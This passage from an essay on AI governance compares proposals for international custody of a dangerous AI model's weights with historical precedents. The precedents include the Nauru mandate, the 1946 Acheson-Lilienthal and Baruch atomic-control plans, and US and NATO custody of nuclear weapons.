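The Court never ruled on the claim, because Australia and Nauru settled on 10 August 1993. Under the *Agreement between Australia and the Republic of Nauru* (PacLII, 1993), Australia promised A$107 million, of which A$57 million was due by the end of August 1994 and the rest over twenty years, adjusted for inflation. Australia did not accept responsibility for the land. In 1966 the Nauruans had cited an estimate of A$91 million for restoring the land the trustees had mined, and Australian prices had risen about sevenfold by 1993.

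Nauru also gave up all its claims against Britain and New Zealand, which had not taken part in the case. Australia then asked them to contribute. The Independent reported that Australia would ask Britain for £16 million, roughly a third of the total. Britain paid £5.74 million, about A$12 million, and stated in the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1994) that it had never been liable to Nauru or Australia. New Zealand paid A$12 million on similar terms, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade.

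At face value, Australia was left with about A$83 million of the A$107 million, or 78 per cent. The 1919 agreement had entitled Britain to as much of the phosphate as Australia, though most of it went to Australia and New Zealand. Australia, the operator, bore most of the cost partly because Nauru had sued it alone, and the others paid what they were willing to pay. States that plan to hold a model together would do better to agree on their shares of any damages in advance. Otherwise the state with the storage site has a good reason to refuse to store the model, or to insist on full control in return for the risk.

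### A trustee that refused supervision

South Africa governed neighbouring South West Africa, now Namibia, under a mandate from 1920. When the League dissolved in 1946, South Africa asked to annex the territory. The General Assembly refused. South Africa declined to place the territory under UN trusteeship and within a few years stopped sending reports.

The International Court advised in 1950 that the mandate for South West Africa had outlived the League. South Africa therefore had to report to the UN and forward petitions, but the Charter did not oblige it to conclude a trusteeship agreement. The opinion was not binding, and South Africa did not comply.

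Ethiopia and Liberia, two former members of the League, sued South Africa in 1960 to get a binding judgment, partly over apartheid. In 1966 the judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided the case against them. The majority reasoned that South Africa's duties towards the inhabitants were owed to the League as a body, so individual members had no right to enforce them. The League no longer existed, and the inhabitants could not sue because they were not a state.

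The General Assembly ended the mandate later that year, and in 1967 it created a council of eleven states to govern the territory until independence. South Africa never let the council in. In 1971 the Court advised that South Africa was there illegally and must leave. Namibia became independent in 1990, more than twenty-three years after the mandate legally ended.

For most of that time, a small body of states had the legal authority to run a territory but could not enter it. An international custodian would be in much the same position if the host state closed the site. Its treaty could at least specify which states may enforce its terms and who takes over if the supervising body ceases to exist. Neither provision would have enabled the council of eleven to enter the territory, but the one on enforcement would probably have changed the result in 1966.

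### Nuclear tests in a trust territory

Japan had held the Marshall Islands and other Pacific islands under a mandate that prohibited military bases. The United States captured them in the Second World War and wanted to keep bases there. The UN Charter allowed this by creating a special category of trust territory, the strategic area, which the Security Council supervised instead of the General Assembly. The United States has a veto in the Security Council, so it could block any decision about its own trusteeship.

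The 1947 trusteeship agreement for the Pacific Islands let the United States close parts of the territory for security reasons and decide how far UN reporting and visits applied in those parts. Nobody could change the agreement's terms without US consent.

The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, all but the first two after it became trustee. In March 1954 the largest of them, Castle Bravo, spread radioactive fallout over inhabited atolls. Marshallese leaders petitioned the UN to stop the tests or at least make them safer. The Trusteeship Council recommended precautions, and testing continued for four more years. American officials defended the tests as necessary for peace and security, the first aim of trusteeship listed in Article 76 of the UN Charter.

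This is perhaps the most worrying precedent for a dangerous model, because the trustee used what it held for weapons and could claim that the terms of the trust allowed it. If a treaty required a custodian to use a model "for international security," any member that wanted help with a cyberattack could make the same argument. An exception for national security would also keep inspectors away from the runs they most needed to see.

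### What the system achieved

The system also kept one important promise. The UN supervised eleven trust territories, which seven states administered, and by 1994 all of them had reached self-government or independence, some by joining a neighbouring country. The last was Palau, part of the American strategic territory. Iraq had become independent in 1932, and the League's Assembly recalled this with some pride at its final session, in its *Resolution on Mandates* (1946).

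It is hard to say how much of this was due to trusteeship, because colonies without it became independent at about the same time. Tanganyika, a British trust territory, became independent in 1961. Its neighbours Uganda and Kenya, which Britain ruled without UN trusteeship, followed in 1962 and 1963.

Italian Somaliland is better evidence. Its trusteeship agreement gave Italy ten years to administer the territory, which became independent in 1960, a few months before the deadline. British Somaliland became independent the same week, so the deadline may not have made much difference. But the UN had set it in 1950, when few African colonies had a date for independence. A fixed date is the simplest release rule because the trustee does not have to judge whether anyone is ready.

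Petitions and meetings also left a record that helped Nauru decades later. In November 1967 its head chief, Hammer DeRoburt, told the Trusteeship Council that his people would keep seeking a just settlement over the mined land. Australia later argued in The Hague that the islanders had waived their claim and that the UN had released the trustees by ending the trusteeship. The Court checked the UN's records and rejected both arguments by twelve votes to one.

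The visiting mission and the Trusteeship Council did not get the land restored, but they gave the islanders a forum that recorded their objections. A comparable record for a model would have to include every run and every request for a run, in a form the operator could not edit. The record would be useful even if the supervisors had no power to stop anything, as long as someone later had the standing to rely on it.

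### Where the comparison breaks down

The beneficiaries of a mandate were peoples. In the Nauru judgment, the Court quoted its 1971 opinion that they "were admitted to have interests of their own". They could form a council, send a petition and contradict what the trustee said about them. No people has that relationship to a set of model weights, and humanity as a whole has no representative who could complain about the custodian.

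The trust was also meant to end, with the trustee handing power to the people for whom it had held the territory. Nauru was able to sue because its trust had ended and it had become a state. A model custodian could not end its trust in the same way, because releasing a dangerous model to the public might cause the harm that the custodian exists to prevent. The trust might have to last until defences improved or the model no longer gave anyone an advantage, which would give the custodian more time to get used to its powers.

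A territory also needs a government. Somebody had to run courts and schools on Nauru whether or not anyone mined phosphate, so the League could hardly have asked a trustee to hold the island without governing it. Weights on a disk need only a guard and a power supply. The record of mandates is therefore a warning mainly about holders whose job includes running what they hold, not proof that every international holder ends up in control. A model custodian would take on that kind of job as soon as its members asked it to test the model or use it to look for software flaws.

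In other ways a model is harder to supervise than a territory. It can be copied, and its misuse may not be visible from outside, whereas the damage from phosphate mining on Nauru was visible from a ship.

### Plans to revive the Trusteeship Council

The Trusteeship Council suspended its work on 1 November 1994, a month after Palau's independence, but it still exists. Its members are now the five permanent members of the Security Council, according to the United Nations' *Trusteeship Council*. The United Nations' *مجلس الوصاية* ("Trusteeship Council", 2025), an automatic transcript, records that they met in December 2025, elected a president and vice-president, and noted a letter from the Marshall Islands that had arrived the day before.

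Several people have proposed new work for the Trusteeship Council. In his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres invited states to turn the Council into a forum acting on behalf of future generations. It could advise on global risks and on the long-term management of the global commons, which no state owns. The Parliament of the World's Religions' *Repurposing the Trusteeship Council* proposes amending the UN Charter to make the Council a trustee for future generations, who are even less able than humanity at large to instruct a trustee.

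In *The Opportunity in the Storm*, Damodaran (2025), a former UN official, asks whether a renewed Council could be the trustee of AI as part of the global commons. It would concentrate on action and leave debate to the General Assembly. Networks of academics would supply it with evidence, much as the UN's climate panel does for governments, and it would help countries copy uses of AI that had worked elsewhere. No state could exempt itself from agreed action, including domestic regulation. The Council would also consult banks and private funders about the costs to poorer countries, and would try to prevent future harm. SDG Action's *A new trustee for the global commons* had earlier assigned the Council nearly the same tasks for climate change, often in the same words, so the plan was probably not designed with AI in mind.

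None of these plans would give the Council any weights, keys or chips to hold, so the answer to all six questions would be no. The word "trustee" is slightly misleading, because the old Council never held a territory. Australia and the other administering states were the trustees, and the Council supervised them. If the same arrangement applied to AI, the companies or states that have the models would keep them, and the Council would read their reports, hear complaints and visit by appointment.

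Each member of the Trusteeship Council has one vote and a majority decides, so the five permanent members of the Security Council have no veto there. This is unusual and could help a joint custodian. But all five must ratify any amendment to the Charter, and they would be unlikely to give real powers over AI to a body in which three of them could outvote the other two.

The UN has set up separate bodies for AI, including a scientific panel that presents annual reports to a meeting of governments and others. The panel assesses the technology but does not hold models. The Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* calls for a UN framework convention on artificial general intelligence (usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work) and a feasibility study for a new agency.

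Damodaran thinks such an agency would be harder to create than the International Atomic Energy Agency was, because companies have so much power over AI, while atomic energy belonged to governments. The atomic agency opened in 1957, eleven years after the United States and the Soviet Union had failed to agree on a much stronger body, so it was not the immediate UN response to the discovery of atomic energy that he describes.

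## The 1946 plans for international ownership of atomic energy

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on an international body that would have controlled the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Its American designers first considered letting states keep their plants under inspection by an international agency, but decided unanimously that this would not work. They were writing about mines and factories, but they made what is probably the most thorough argument that an international body holding something dangerous has to operate it.

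In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, deputy to the US Secretary of State, began preparing the American position for a new UN commission on atomic energy. It gave most of the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a government-owned electricity producer. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first bombs, did the most to shape the result. In March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out what historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal plan.

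### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

Many people in 1946 wanted to ban atomic weapons and send inspectors to enforce the ban. But a country that wants atomic electricity and one that wants atomic bombs take most of the same steps. Both mine uranium, refine it and run reactors, which make plutonium that can fuel another reactor or go into a bomb. Since a reactor alone does not prove a violation, an inspector has to work out what its owner intends to do with the plutonium. The owner may be the same government that controls the inspector's entry to the country.

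This would take many inspectors. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 for one plant that separated uranium-235, the other bomb material, by diffusion. The inspectors would have to question people of every rank and track where scientists worked, probably including students. Their hosts would resent them and worry about industrial secrets, and sooner or later someone would allege bribery or threats.

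The consultants also doubted that good scientists would take the job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Without good scientists, the agency would soon fall behind, and its staff could not search for factories that worked on principles they had never heard of.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report considered national rivalry more serious than any of the practical problems of inspection. If states may own plants that could make bombs, each has to guess what the others are doing, and the fear that another state will build a bomb first is a reason to cheat. More inspectors would not remove that fear, and their questions might increase it.

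### Why the authority had to own and operate the plants

The consultants proposed to ban the activity itself, whatever its purpose. Only an international Atomic Development Authority could lawfully mine uranium or make plutonium, so a mine opened by anyone else would be a violation. Inspectors would only have to find the mine, without establishing what it was for. A secret programme would also have to cover every step from the mine to the bomb, which the consultants thought was too large an effort to hide.

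States wanted electricity and radioactive materials for medicine and research, so somebody still had to mine uranium and make plutonium. The consultants rejected the suggestion that mankind should abandon the whole field and forget it, because they thought nobody could suppress the desire to know. Their plan therefore required the Authority to do the dangerous work itself.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report classed an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems in making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 from it, and turning that into a weapon. Mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on explosives would therefore go to an international Atomic Development Authority. States and companies could use radioactive tracers freely and run small research reactors under licence. With some supervision, they could also run power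 stations on "denatured" fuel, which was mixed with a substance that made it hard to use in a bomb. The Authority would own this fuel and lease it out on terms that gave its staff a right to visit.

The consultants estimated that a state that diverted the fuel from one power station would need two or three years to make a few bombs. But the fuel had to come from the dangerous plants, which the Authority would run and which also generated electricity. The Authority would have had to produce about one kilowatt for each kilowatt from a safe reactor, so it would have supplied roughly half of the world's atomic power as well as guarding dangerous material.

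The consultants expected the Authority's engineers to be better at detecting evasion than inspectors would be. An engineer who came to help a power station with its reactor would understand what he saw, and the operators would have a reason to show him around. The Authority could also choose designs that were easy to audit, and leave ore deposits in the ground if they would be hard to track. Only raw materials would need inspection on a large scale. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the state to give it access.

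Only the Authority would have done research on atomic explosives, because the consultants thought that a body ignorant of new kinds of bomb could not recognise the preparations for one. The staff of an organisation meant to prevent atomic war would thus have become the world's leading experts on atomic bombs. The consultants said much less about who would control this staff. They suggested that the Security Council might oversee the Authority roughly as committees of Congress oversee American agencies, and left the details to whoever wrote the charter.

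Later events support the Acheson-Lilienthal report's view that the holder has to keep up with the science. An agency that only guarded the 1946 boundary between dangerous and safe activities would have missed later dangers. The report said that nobody would be able to maintain on earth the fusion reactions that power the sun for the foreseeable future, but the United States exploded a fusion device in 1952. Denaturing was also less reliable than hoped. In 1962 the United States exploded a bomb made with plutonium from power-reactor fuel, which is fairly close to what the report meant by denatured plutonium.

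### Dispersal of the plants against seizure

In 1946 the large American atomic plants were all on US soil, so other countries had to rely on American good intentions or start their own programmes. The consultants wanted the Authority to build plants and keep stockpiles in several countries, with a plan for their locations written into its charter.

The consultants did not think the Authority could defend a plant against the country around it. A UN guard would be little more than a token. The protection was that if one state seized the plant on its territory, the others could seize the plants on theirs and would be no worse off. The seizure would also be a public warning. They estimated that after a seizure, a state would need a year or more to make enough bombs to influence a war (*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Famous Trials).

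The plan therefore assumed that a host state would be able, though not authorized, to seize what it hosted. A custodian of model weights would have to assume the same, but the plan's remedy works less well for weights. Suppose that five states each host a complete, readable copy of a model, with chips to run it. If one state seizes its copy, the other four can seize theirs, so none gains a lasting lead. However, the first state could be running the model the same day, whereas a state that seized atomic facilities in 1946 would have needed a year to make use of them. The other four would have to respond at once, and by that evening all five might have the model, leaving the custodian with no copies. Hosting more copies would also create more opportunities for theft.

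Unlike the plutonium in the consultants' plan, a model's weights can be encrypted. The states could divide the key among the five sites, so that anyone who seized one site would get an unreadable file. This would probably protect against seizure better than dispersal does, although any group of sites large enough to withhold the key could block access to the model.

### What Baruch changed

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the American plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the Authority and most of its functions but was more flexible about ownership. Baruch asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities. The consultants had wanted the Authority to own or lease all useful uranium deposits, whereas Baruch let the form of control vary from mine to mine.

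Baruch was much stricter about punishment. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto sanctions, including sanctions against itself. Baruch wanted immediate and certain penalties, with no veto to protect a state that broke the atomic treaty. He thought there would be little time to respond, because a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

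A rule of this kind might have mattered for a small country with a powerful friend on the Council, but it probably would have done little about the United States or the Soviet Union. To punish either of them, the other states would have had to go to war, and a majority vote would not have given them the forces to do so. The Charter's right of self-defence also already allowed them to act despite a veto. Acheson later wrote that the promise of swift punishment added nothing to a treaty and was almost certain to prevent the Soviet Union from accepting one.

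### Who would disarm first

Under the American plan, the Authority would begin work in stages, starting with surveys and control of uranium everywhere, then moving to the production plants, and dealing with bombs last. In the letter forwarding the report, Acheson's committee pointed out that the United States did not have to stop making bombs when the Authority opened. It would have to stop at some stage, but the committee left the date to the American government. Baruch said that once the control system was working and the punishments were in place, manufacture would end and the parties would dispose of the existing bombs as the treaty provided.

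The consultants told American readers that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed halfway. Soviet officials could read this too, and the plan would have required them to admit foreign geologists and give up their uranium while the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, went on making them.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet representative, Gromyko (1946), proposed a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, which reversed the order of Baruch's steps. N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* reported that the parties would ban the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violations. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information, another would advise on preventing harmful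 uses, and the veto would stay.

Only the United States had any bombs to destroy, and it would have given them up in three months with no way to check that nobody else was building any. At the end of July, Gromyko told a committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*.

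### The vote and the explanations for the failure

On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The next day Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, described the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement.

That was too hopeful. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) records a much longer list of Soviet objections. Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote. But he accused the United States of seeking a monopoly and of using continued bomb production as political pressure. He also insisted that a ban should not wait for a control system, and criticised the idea of an authority that owned and managed plants. In March he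 added that unlimited control by such an authority would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs, according to Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*. International ownership was therefore an obstacle in itself, and the Soviet Union would probably have objected to the consultants' version as well as to Baruch's. In June 1947 it offered periodic inspection of plants that stayed in national hands, which was roughly the arrangement the consultants had first rejected. The commission gave up in 1948.

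Historians disagree about whether any plan could have succeeded. David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin was determined to have his own bomb. Stalin ordered an all-out programme in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and ten months before Baruch's speech. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* fit this view. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

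In *The Winning Weapon* (1980), Gregg Herken puts more of the blame on Washington. He describes an American government that expected its atomic monopoly to last and saw little reason to trade it away. Even the members of Acheson's committee disagreed about how long it would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. The scientists Vannevar Bush and James Conant had estimated in 1944 that the American lead would last three or four years. They were nearly right, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

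Barton Bernstein concluded in a 1974 article that neither government was willing to take the risks that the other required. This seems to fit the two proposals best, since each required the other side to expose itself first. But if Holloway is right about Stalin, more generous American terms would have changed little. The United States never offered such terms, so there is no way to know. The order of steps would be just as awkward for a custodian of AI models. A state whose companies were ahead would want everyone else's models in custody before it handed over its own, and the other states would suspect that it would never do so.

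### The six questions

If the American plan had come fully into force, it would have divided the six powers roughly like this.

| Power | Atomic Development Authority | State with a plant on its territory | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possess the uranium and dangerous plants | Yes | Not lawfully, but it could seize the plant | No |
| Block their use | Yes, by refusing licences and fuel | Only by illegal interference | No |
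| Use them | Yes, for power and research, including research on explosives | Only the electricity and leased fuel | Only leased fuel |
| Alter them | Yes, for example by denaturing fuel | Not lawfully | No |
| Decide on release | Yes, within its charter | Could apply for a licence | Could apply for a licence |
| Destroy them | Probably, within its charter | Not lawfully, but it would be able to | No |

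The consultants gave nearly every lawful power over atomic energy to one international authority. They did not try to separate custody from control. They thought control was far less dangerous when no single nation had it.

### Whether the argument applies to a finished model

The 1946 reasons for international ownership are weaker for a trained model. A reactor makes new plutonium every day, and somebody has to load and unload the reactor and account for what it produces. An outsider who sees only the records cannot be sure how much plutonium there is. A file of weights does not grow, so a few people could replace the 300 inspectors, checking the file's fingerprint and making sure nobody has connected the disk to any chips.

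The consultants' best idea is also an argument for custody. If nobody may run the model, any run is a violation, and the inspector does not need to know its purpose. If the custodian may run the model for defensive purposes, the inspector has to determine what each run was for. This is difficult because a search for flaws in hospital software looks much the same whether the person who ordered it wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. An international body that operated a model would therefore face, within its own operations, the same problem that made the consultants give up on inspection.

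The 1946 plans needed an operator because states were not going to give up atomic energy. Giving up one AI model would be a much smaller sacrifice, particularly if weaker models can do most of the harmless work. If the model stands out mainly for its skill at attacking computers, member states might hardly notice the loss, though they would also lose its help in finding flaws in their own systems.

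The consultants would object that such a custodian could not understand a model without running it. How dangerous a model is also depends on what other models can do and how good defences have become. A model that was alarming when the states locked it away might be ordinary two years later. Staff who had never worked with it could not tell whether this had happened, and might keep it locked up for no reason or release it too early. Hiring people who work with comparable models elsewhere would help, but they would still be guessing about this one.

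A more serious difficulty is that locking up one model does not stop companies from training the next. The Authority that the consultants proposed would have taken over the mines and the plants so that nobody else could make the material for bombs. Five states that only hold one model would be like a UN guard watching the American bombs of 1946 while the plants that made them stayed in production. Secrecy is also easier now. The consultants expected any hidden bomb programme to be large enough to detect, but nothing comparable would expose someone who had kept a copy of the weights.

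This is a strong argument against relying on custody alone to control dangerous AI. The training of new models and the chips it requires correspond to the uranium plants, and several current proposals apply ideas from the 1946 plans to them. The argument is much weaker against locking up one finished model as a limited measure, so long as the states can do without running it and have some reason to believe that no other copy exists.

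## Nuclear weapons held by one party and usable by another

After the 1946 plan for international ownership failed, the states that built nuclear weapons kept them, but the party that held a weapon was not always the one that could use it. In the United States, a civilian agency held the bombs that the armed forces were to drop. In Western Europe around 1960, American guards had custody of warheads that were already on allied aircraft and missiles. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 long-range warheads that only Moscow could launch. Only the European arrangement still exists, and it now relies on coded locks as well as guards.

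### The Atomic Energy Commission's bombs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the Atomic Energy Commission, a body of five civilians, in charge of developing, making and keeping atomic weapons. The Commission held the weapons unless the president ordered it to deliver them to the armed forces. The Army handed over its stockpile in the last weeks of 1946. In April 1947 President Truman learned, to his dismay, that the country had about thirteen bombs, none of them assembled.

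The armed forces began asking for the bombs back almost at once, according to the *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a secret Pentagon account, now largely declassified, by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). In November 1947 General Brereton, who chaired the committee linking the forces to the Commission, wrote that the forces could be ready at all times only if they had "actual custody of the completed weapons". He and his colleagues also thought that soldiers could not rely on the bombs in war unless they handled them in peacetime. Norris Bradbury, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. His scientists also learned how to improve the design by inspecting the stockpile.

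In May 1948 the military side defined custody as accounting for the weapons, guarding, inspecting and repairing them, and lending them out for training and scientific study. The definition did not include using them, but a custodian that does all of this learns nearly everything it would need to know to use them.

In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, and Truman sent bombers to Britain and West Germany but kept the atomic bombs in the United States. On 21 July Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked him to transfer custody of the stockpile to the armed forces. Forrestal's side argued that a single chain of command should run from the president to the units that would fight, and that a weapon under two authorities might not be ready when it was needed. Truman refused, and on 24 July he said publicly that custody of atomic weapons was a job for the civil authorities. In his formal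 reply he also cited the link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing system and the world situation.

Truman's refusal left legal custody with the Commission, but soldiers still worked on the bombs. The Commission and the armed forces rehearsed an emergency handover, and the forces trained people to take over the whole stockpile if the president changed his mind. By 1950 one storage site, code-named Baker, had eleven Commission employees and about 500 military personnel. The soldiers guarded, inspected and maintained the bombs under the Commission's supervision, and the Commission had too few staff to do this work without them.

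### The transfers from 1950 to 1967

Early bombs came in two parts. A small capsule held the nuclear material, and a large casing held everything else. The crew inserted the capsule before or during the flight. The Commission could therefore keep the capsules in the United States while the forces stored the casings abroad. This worked like a crude split key, since neither part could cause a nuclear explosion alone. The forces then gained custody of the capsules, and finally of whole weapons, in several steps.

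| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Summer 1950 | After the Korean War begins, Truman lets the forces store casings overseas |
| April 1951 | Truman gives the Air Force a small number of capsules, which reach Guam in June |
| September 1952 | Truman accepts that the Defense Department should hold all weapons overseas, and as many at home as readiness requires |
| June 1953 | President Eisenhower approves capsules to match the casings on ships and at bases where no other state's consent is necessary |
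| 1955 | Eisenhower approves sending out bombs of over 600 kilotons, about forty times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, but the Commission keeps custody of them |
| April 1956 | Eisenhower agrees that all finished weapons will pass to the forces automatically in a declared defence emergency |
| February 1959 | Eisenhower transfers the large bombs already at bases and on ships, which leaves the Defense Department with about 82 per cent of the stockpile |
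| February 1967 | President Johnson orders the Commission to hand over the rest |

The 1951 transfer showed how little influence custody gave the Commission. Its new chairman, Gordon Dean, expected to give his views before the president released any nuclear components. When he somehow found out that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had asked for some, he telephoned the White House. But Truman had already decided when he met with Dean. By then, at least one of Dean's colleagues thought the Commission's custody was "an empty concept".

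Eisenhower's rule for the largest bombs was meant to keep them in civilian custody in the field, so the Commission had to post custodians at bomber bases and on ships. The forces complained that a civilian on a warship could reveal to a spy what the ship carried. They also pointed out that crews had to install the capsule before loading the bomb, so an aircraft that took off in a hurry without the capsule would have to land again before it could attack. The rules already let a commander who saw an emergency load the bomb without its capsule, and stated that this did not transfer custody.

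In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission agreed to let military officers act as its custodians on ships, and in February 1957 it extended this to every base with large bombs. The commanding officer became the Commission's representative, so the person who would order a bomb loaded was also responsible for withholding it until the president released it. When Eisenhower gave the armed forces custody in 1959, they gained little that they did not already have in practice.

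The rule for emergencies also changed after a practice alert in June 1955 revealed serious delays. From 1956, any of several senior commanders could trigger the handover of the whole stockpile by declaring a defence emergency. They did not need the president's specific approval for the handover, although using the weapons was a separate decision. In escrow terms, the receiving party could decide that the condition for release had been met. A 1960 revision moved this power from the individual commanders to the Joint Chiefs, who were also part of the receiving party.

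The Commission used its custody to block a transfer at least once. Four days before leaving office in January 1961, Eisenhower ordered it to deliver more weapons. In February its acting chairman told President Kennedy that it would hold them back while Kennedy reviewed the order. Kennedy approved the plan in May, except for additional weapons to support allied forces. The Commission then released only a first instalment until the White House explained what Kennedy meant by a "substantial reserve". The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) describes the effect on deliveries as "not really critical", mainly because production was already running late, but it also records concern about the effect on war plans. The Commission could delay new deliveries but had no power over the thousands of weapons the forces already had.

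By 1966 the Commission was due to keep at most 1,800 weapons, about 6 per cent of the stockpile, in storage sites that belonged to the Defense Department. The Commission itself proposed to give them up, which would save 36 jobs and $293,000 a year.

### Why civilian custody wore away

No president decided to abolish civilian custody until there was almost none left. Each transfer solved a practical problem, and the problems grew with the arsenal, from thirteen bombs in 1947 to over 12,000 in 1959. Missiles cut the time for a decision from hours to minutes. Newer weapons had the nuclear material sealed inside, so the Commission could no longer withhold it in a separate capsule. Once a warhead was on a missile in a silo, its custodian could only allow the missile to be ready to launch or prevent it.

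Some officials denied that civilians had lost anything important. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told Kennedy in April 1961 that he disagreed that moving weapons to the Defense Department eroded civilian control. The secretary of defense was a civilian, and the armed forces still answered to the president under the law.

Gilpatric was right about authority, but the Commission's custody had also been a physical obstacle. In 1948 an officer who wanted to use a bomb without orders would first have had to get one from another agency. By 1960 many officers had complete bombs within reach, and Eisenhower had approved in advance the use of nuclear weapons for the air defence of the United States. The remaining safeguards against unauthorised use were mostly obedience and the rule that no one should be alone with a weapon.

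A custodian that kept a dangerous AI model for its members' defence could expect similar pressure. If the model could find the flaw that attackers were using against hospitals, the members would want to use the model within hours. They might ask the custodian first to approve some uses in advance, then to keep a readable copy near the people who would run it, and then to let those people guard the copy. All of these requests would be reasonable during an attack. A body that stored a model nobody planned to use could refuse them much more easily.

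### American guards on allied bases

In December 1957 NATO's leaders decided to stockpile nuclear warheads in Europe for allied forces to use in a war. American law did not allow foreign governments to possess American atomic weapons, so the United States proposed to keep custody of the warheads and release them to NATO's commander if fighting broke out. The allies would supply the aircraft, missiles and storage sites, and defend the sites against outside attack.

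The Pentagon defined custody as enough control over access that an ally would need "an act of force" to get a weapon without permission. It did not specify how much force. For weapons that could be readied more slowly, such as artillery shells and short-range missiles, the American detachment could keep the warhead in storage or withhold a plug that the warhead needed to explode. On the Nike Hercules, an anti-aircraft missile that had to stand ready on its launcher, the Americans kept the plug and the motor igniters and controlled the firing console.

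Keeping weapons ready for quick use reduced American control over them, as it had in the United States. In January 1960 NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American general, decided to put some allied forces on quick alert. Two aircraft in each squadron he considered capable stood ready to take off within fifteen minutes with American bombs on board. The Americans could not withhold part of the warhead from the Thor missiles in England and the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey without slowing the launch too much. Launching these missiles required two keys in the control panel, one from an American officer and one from an officer of the host country, so American custody depended on a single key.

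Under a two-key system, the United States and its ally could each block the launch of an American warhead on the ally's missile. But both keys were at the same base, where a few armed men could have taken the American one. Some allies wanted the power to block the use of every warhead in their country. The National Security Archive, a Washington research library that publishes declassified documents, notes that the Italian government wanted "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory.

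In 1958, Pentagon officials assured Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the nuclear parts of weapons would stay separate from aircraft and missiles. In a closed hearing on 2 February 1960, committee members asked whether an allied aircraft loaded with an American bomb met that standard. Representative Chet Holifield thought the bomb might still be in American custody while the aircraft was under guard on the ground, but not "after the wheels are up". Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the committee, thought loading the bomb already gave the ally joint possession. The State and Defense Departments maintained that American custody continued, and that the president could let the aircraft take off if an attack was imminent.

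According to Ramey's *The JCAE and the Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, the argument became public the next morning, when a New York newspaper carried a well-informed story about the hearing. Eisenhower discussed the custody of weapons for allies later that morning. Anderson replied the same afternoon that Congress had passed the 1958 law on the understanding that warheads would remain in American custody.

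### What the committee found

Late in 1960 Holifield and four other members of Congress visited more than fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Consultants from the American weapons laboratories helped them with the report. In a letter to Kennedy on 15 February 1961, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) called the custody system "fictional" and warned of unauthorised use and accidental explosions. It singled out the problems at the Jupiter bases in Italy and Turkey.

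The full report argued that the alert procedures were contrary to what Congress had intended and what officials had told it. It also found that the government had set up much of the system through secret agreements with individual allies and between armed services, without giving Congress the legally required notice. The report called for better protection for weapons against rifle fire, better NATO communications and coded locks on all the weapons in NATO Europe. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who went on the trip, later recalled allied aircraft with nuclear bombs guarded by a single young American with a rifle.

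The committee had its own interest in the matter, because it was also defending its right to approve agreements with allies. But the Pentagon did not really dispute its description. It accepted that the two keys gave joint control over a missile, and argued that the American officer's power to prevent a launch still amounted to full possession of the warhead. That is a strange use of "possession", since a bank can also prevent customers from opening their safe-deposit boxes, and we would not normally say it possesses the jewels inside.

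The dispute over the word also obscured two separate dangers. An allied government might order its troops to take the bombs, and a lone guard could do little more than raise the alarm. Or a single pilot might decide to start a war, and a guard who was awake and willing to shoot could probably stop him. The National Security Archive quotes American officials who worried about both "an ally seizing a weapon" and "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

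### Permissive action links

The remedy was a coded lock, which engineers called a permissive link and later a permissive action link. It prevents a warhead from being armed or fired until someone enters the right code. Higher commanders keep the code away from the base and send it to the custodians only when the president has authorised use. The American guard can therefore no longer hand over a usable bomb, willingly or under duress, and a thief who took an officer's launch key would still lack the code.

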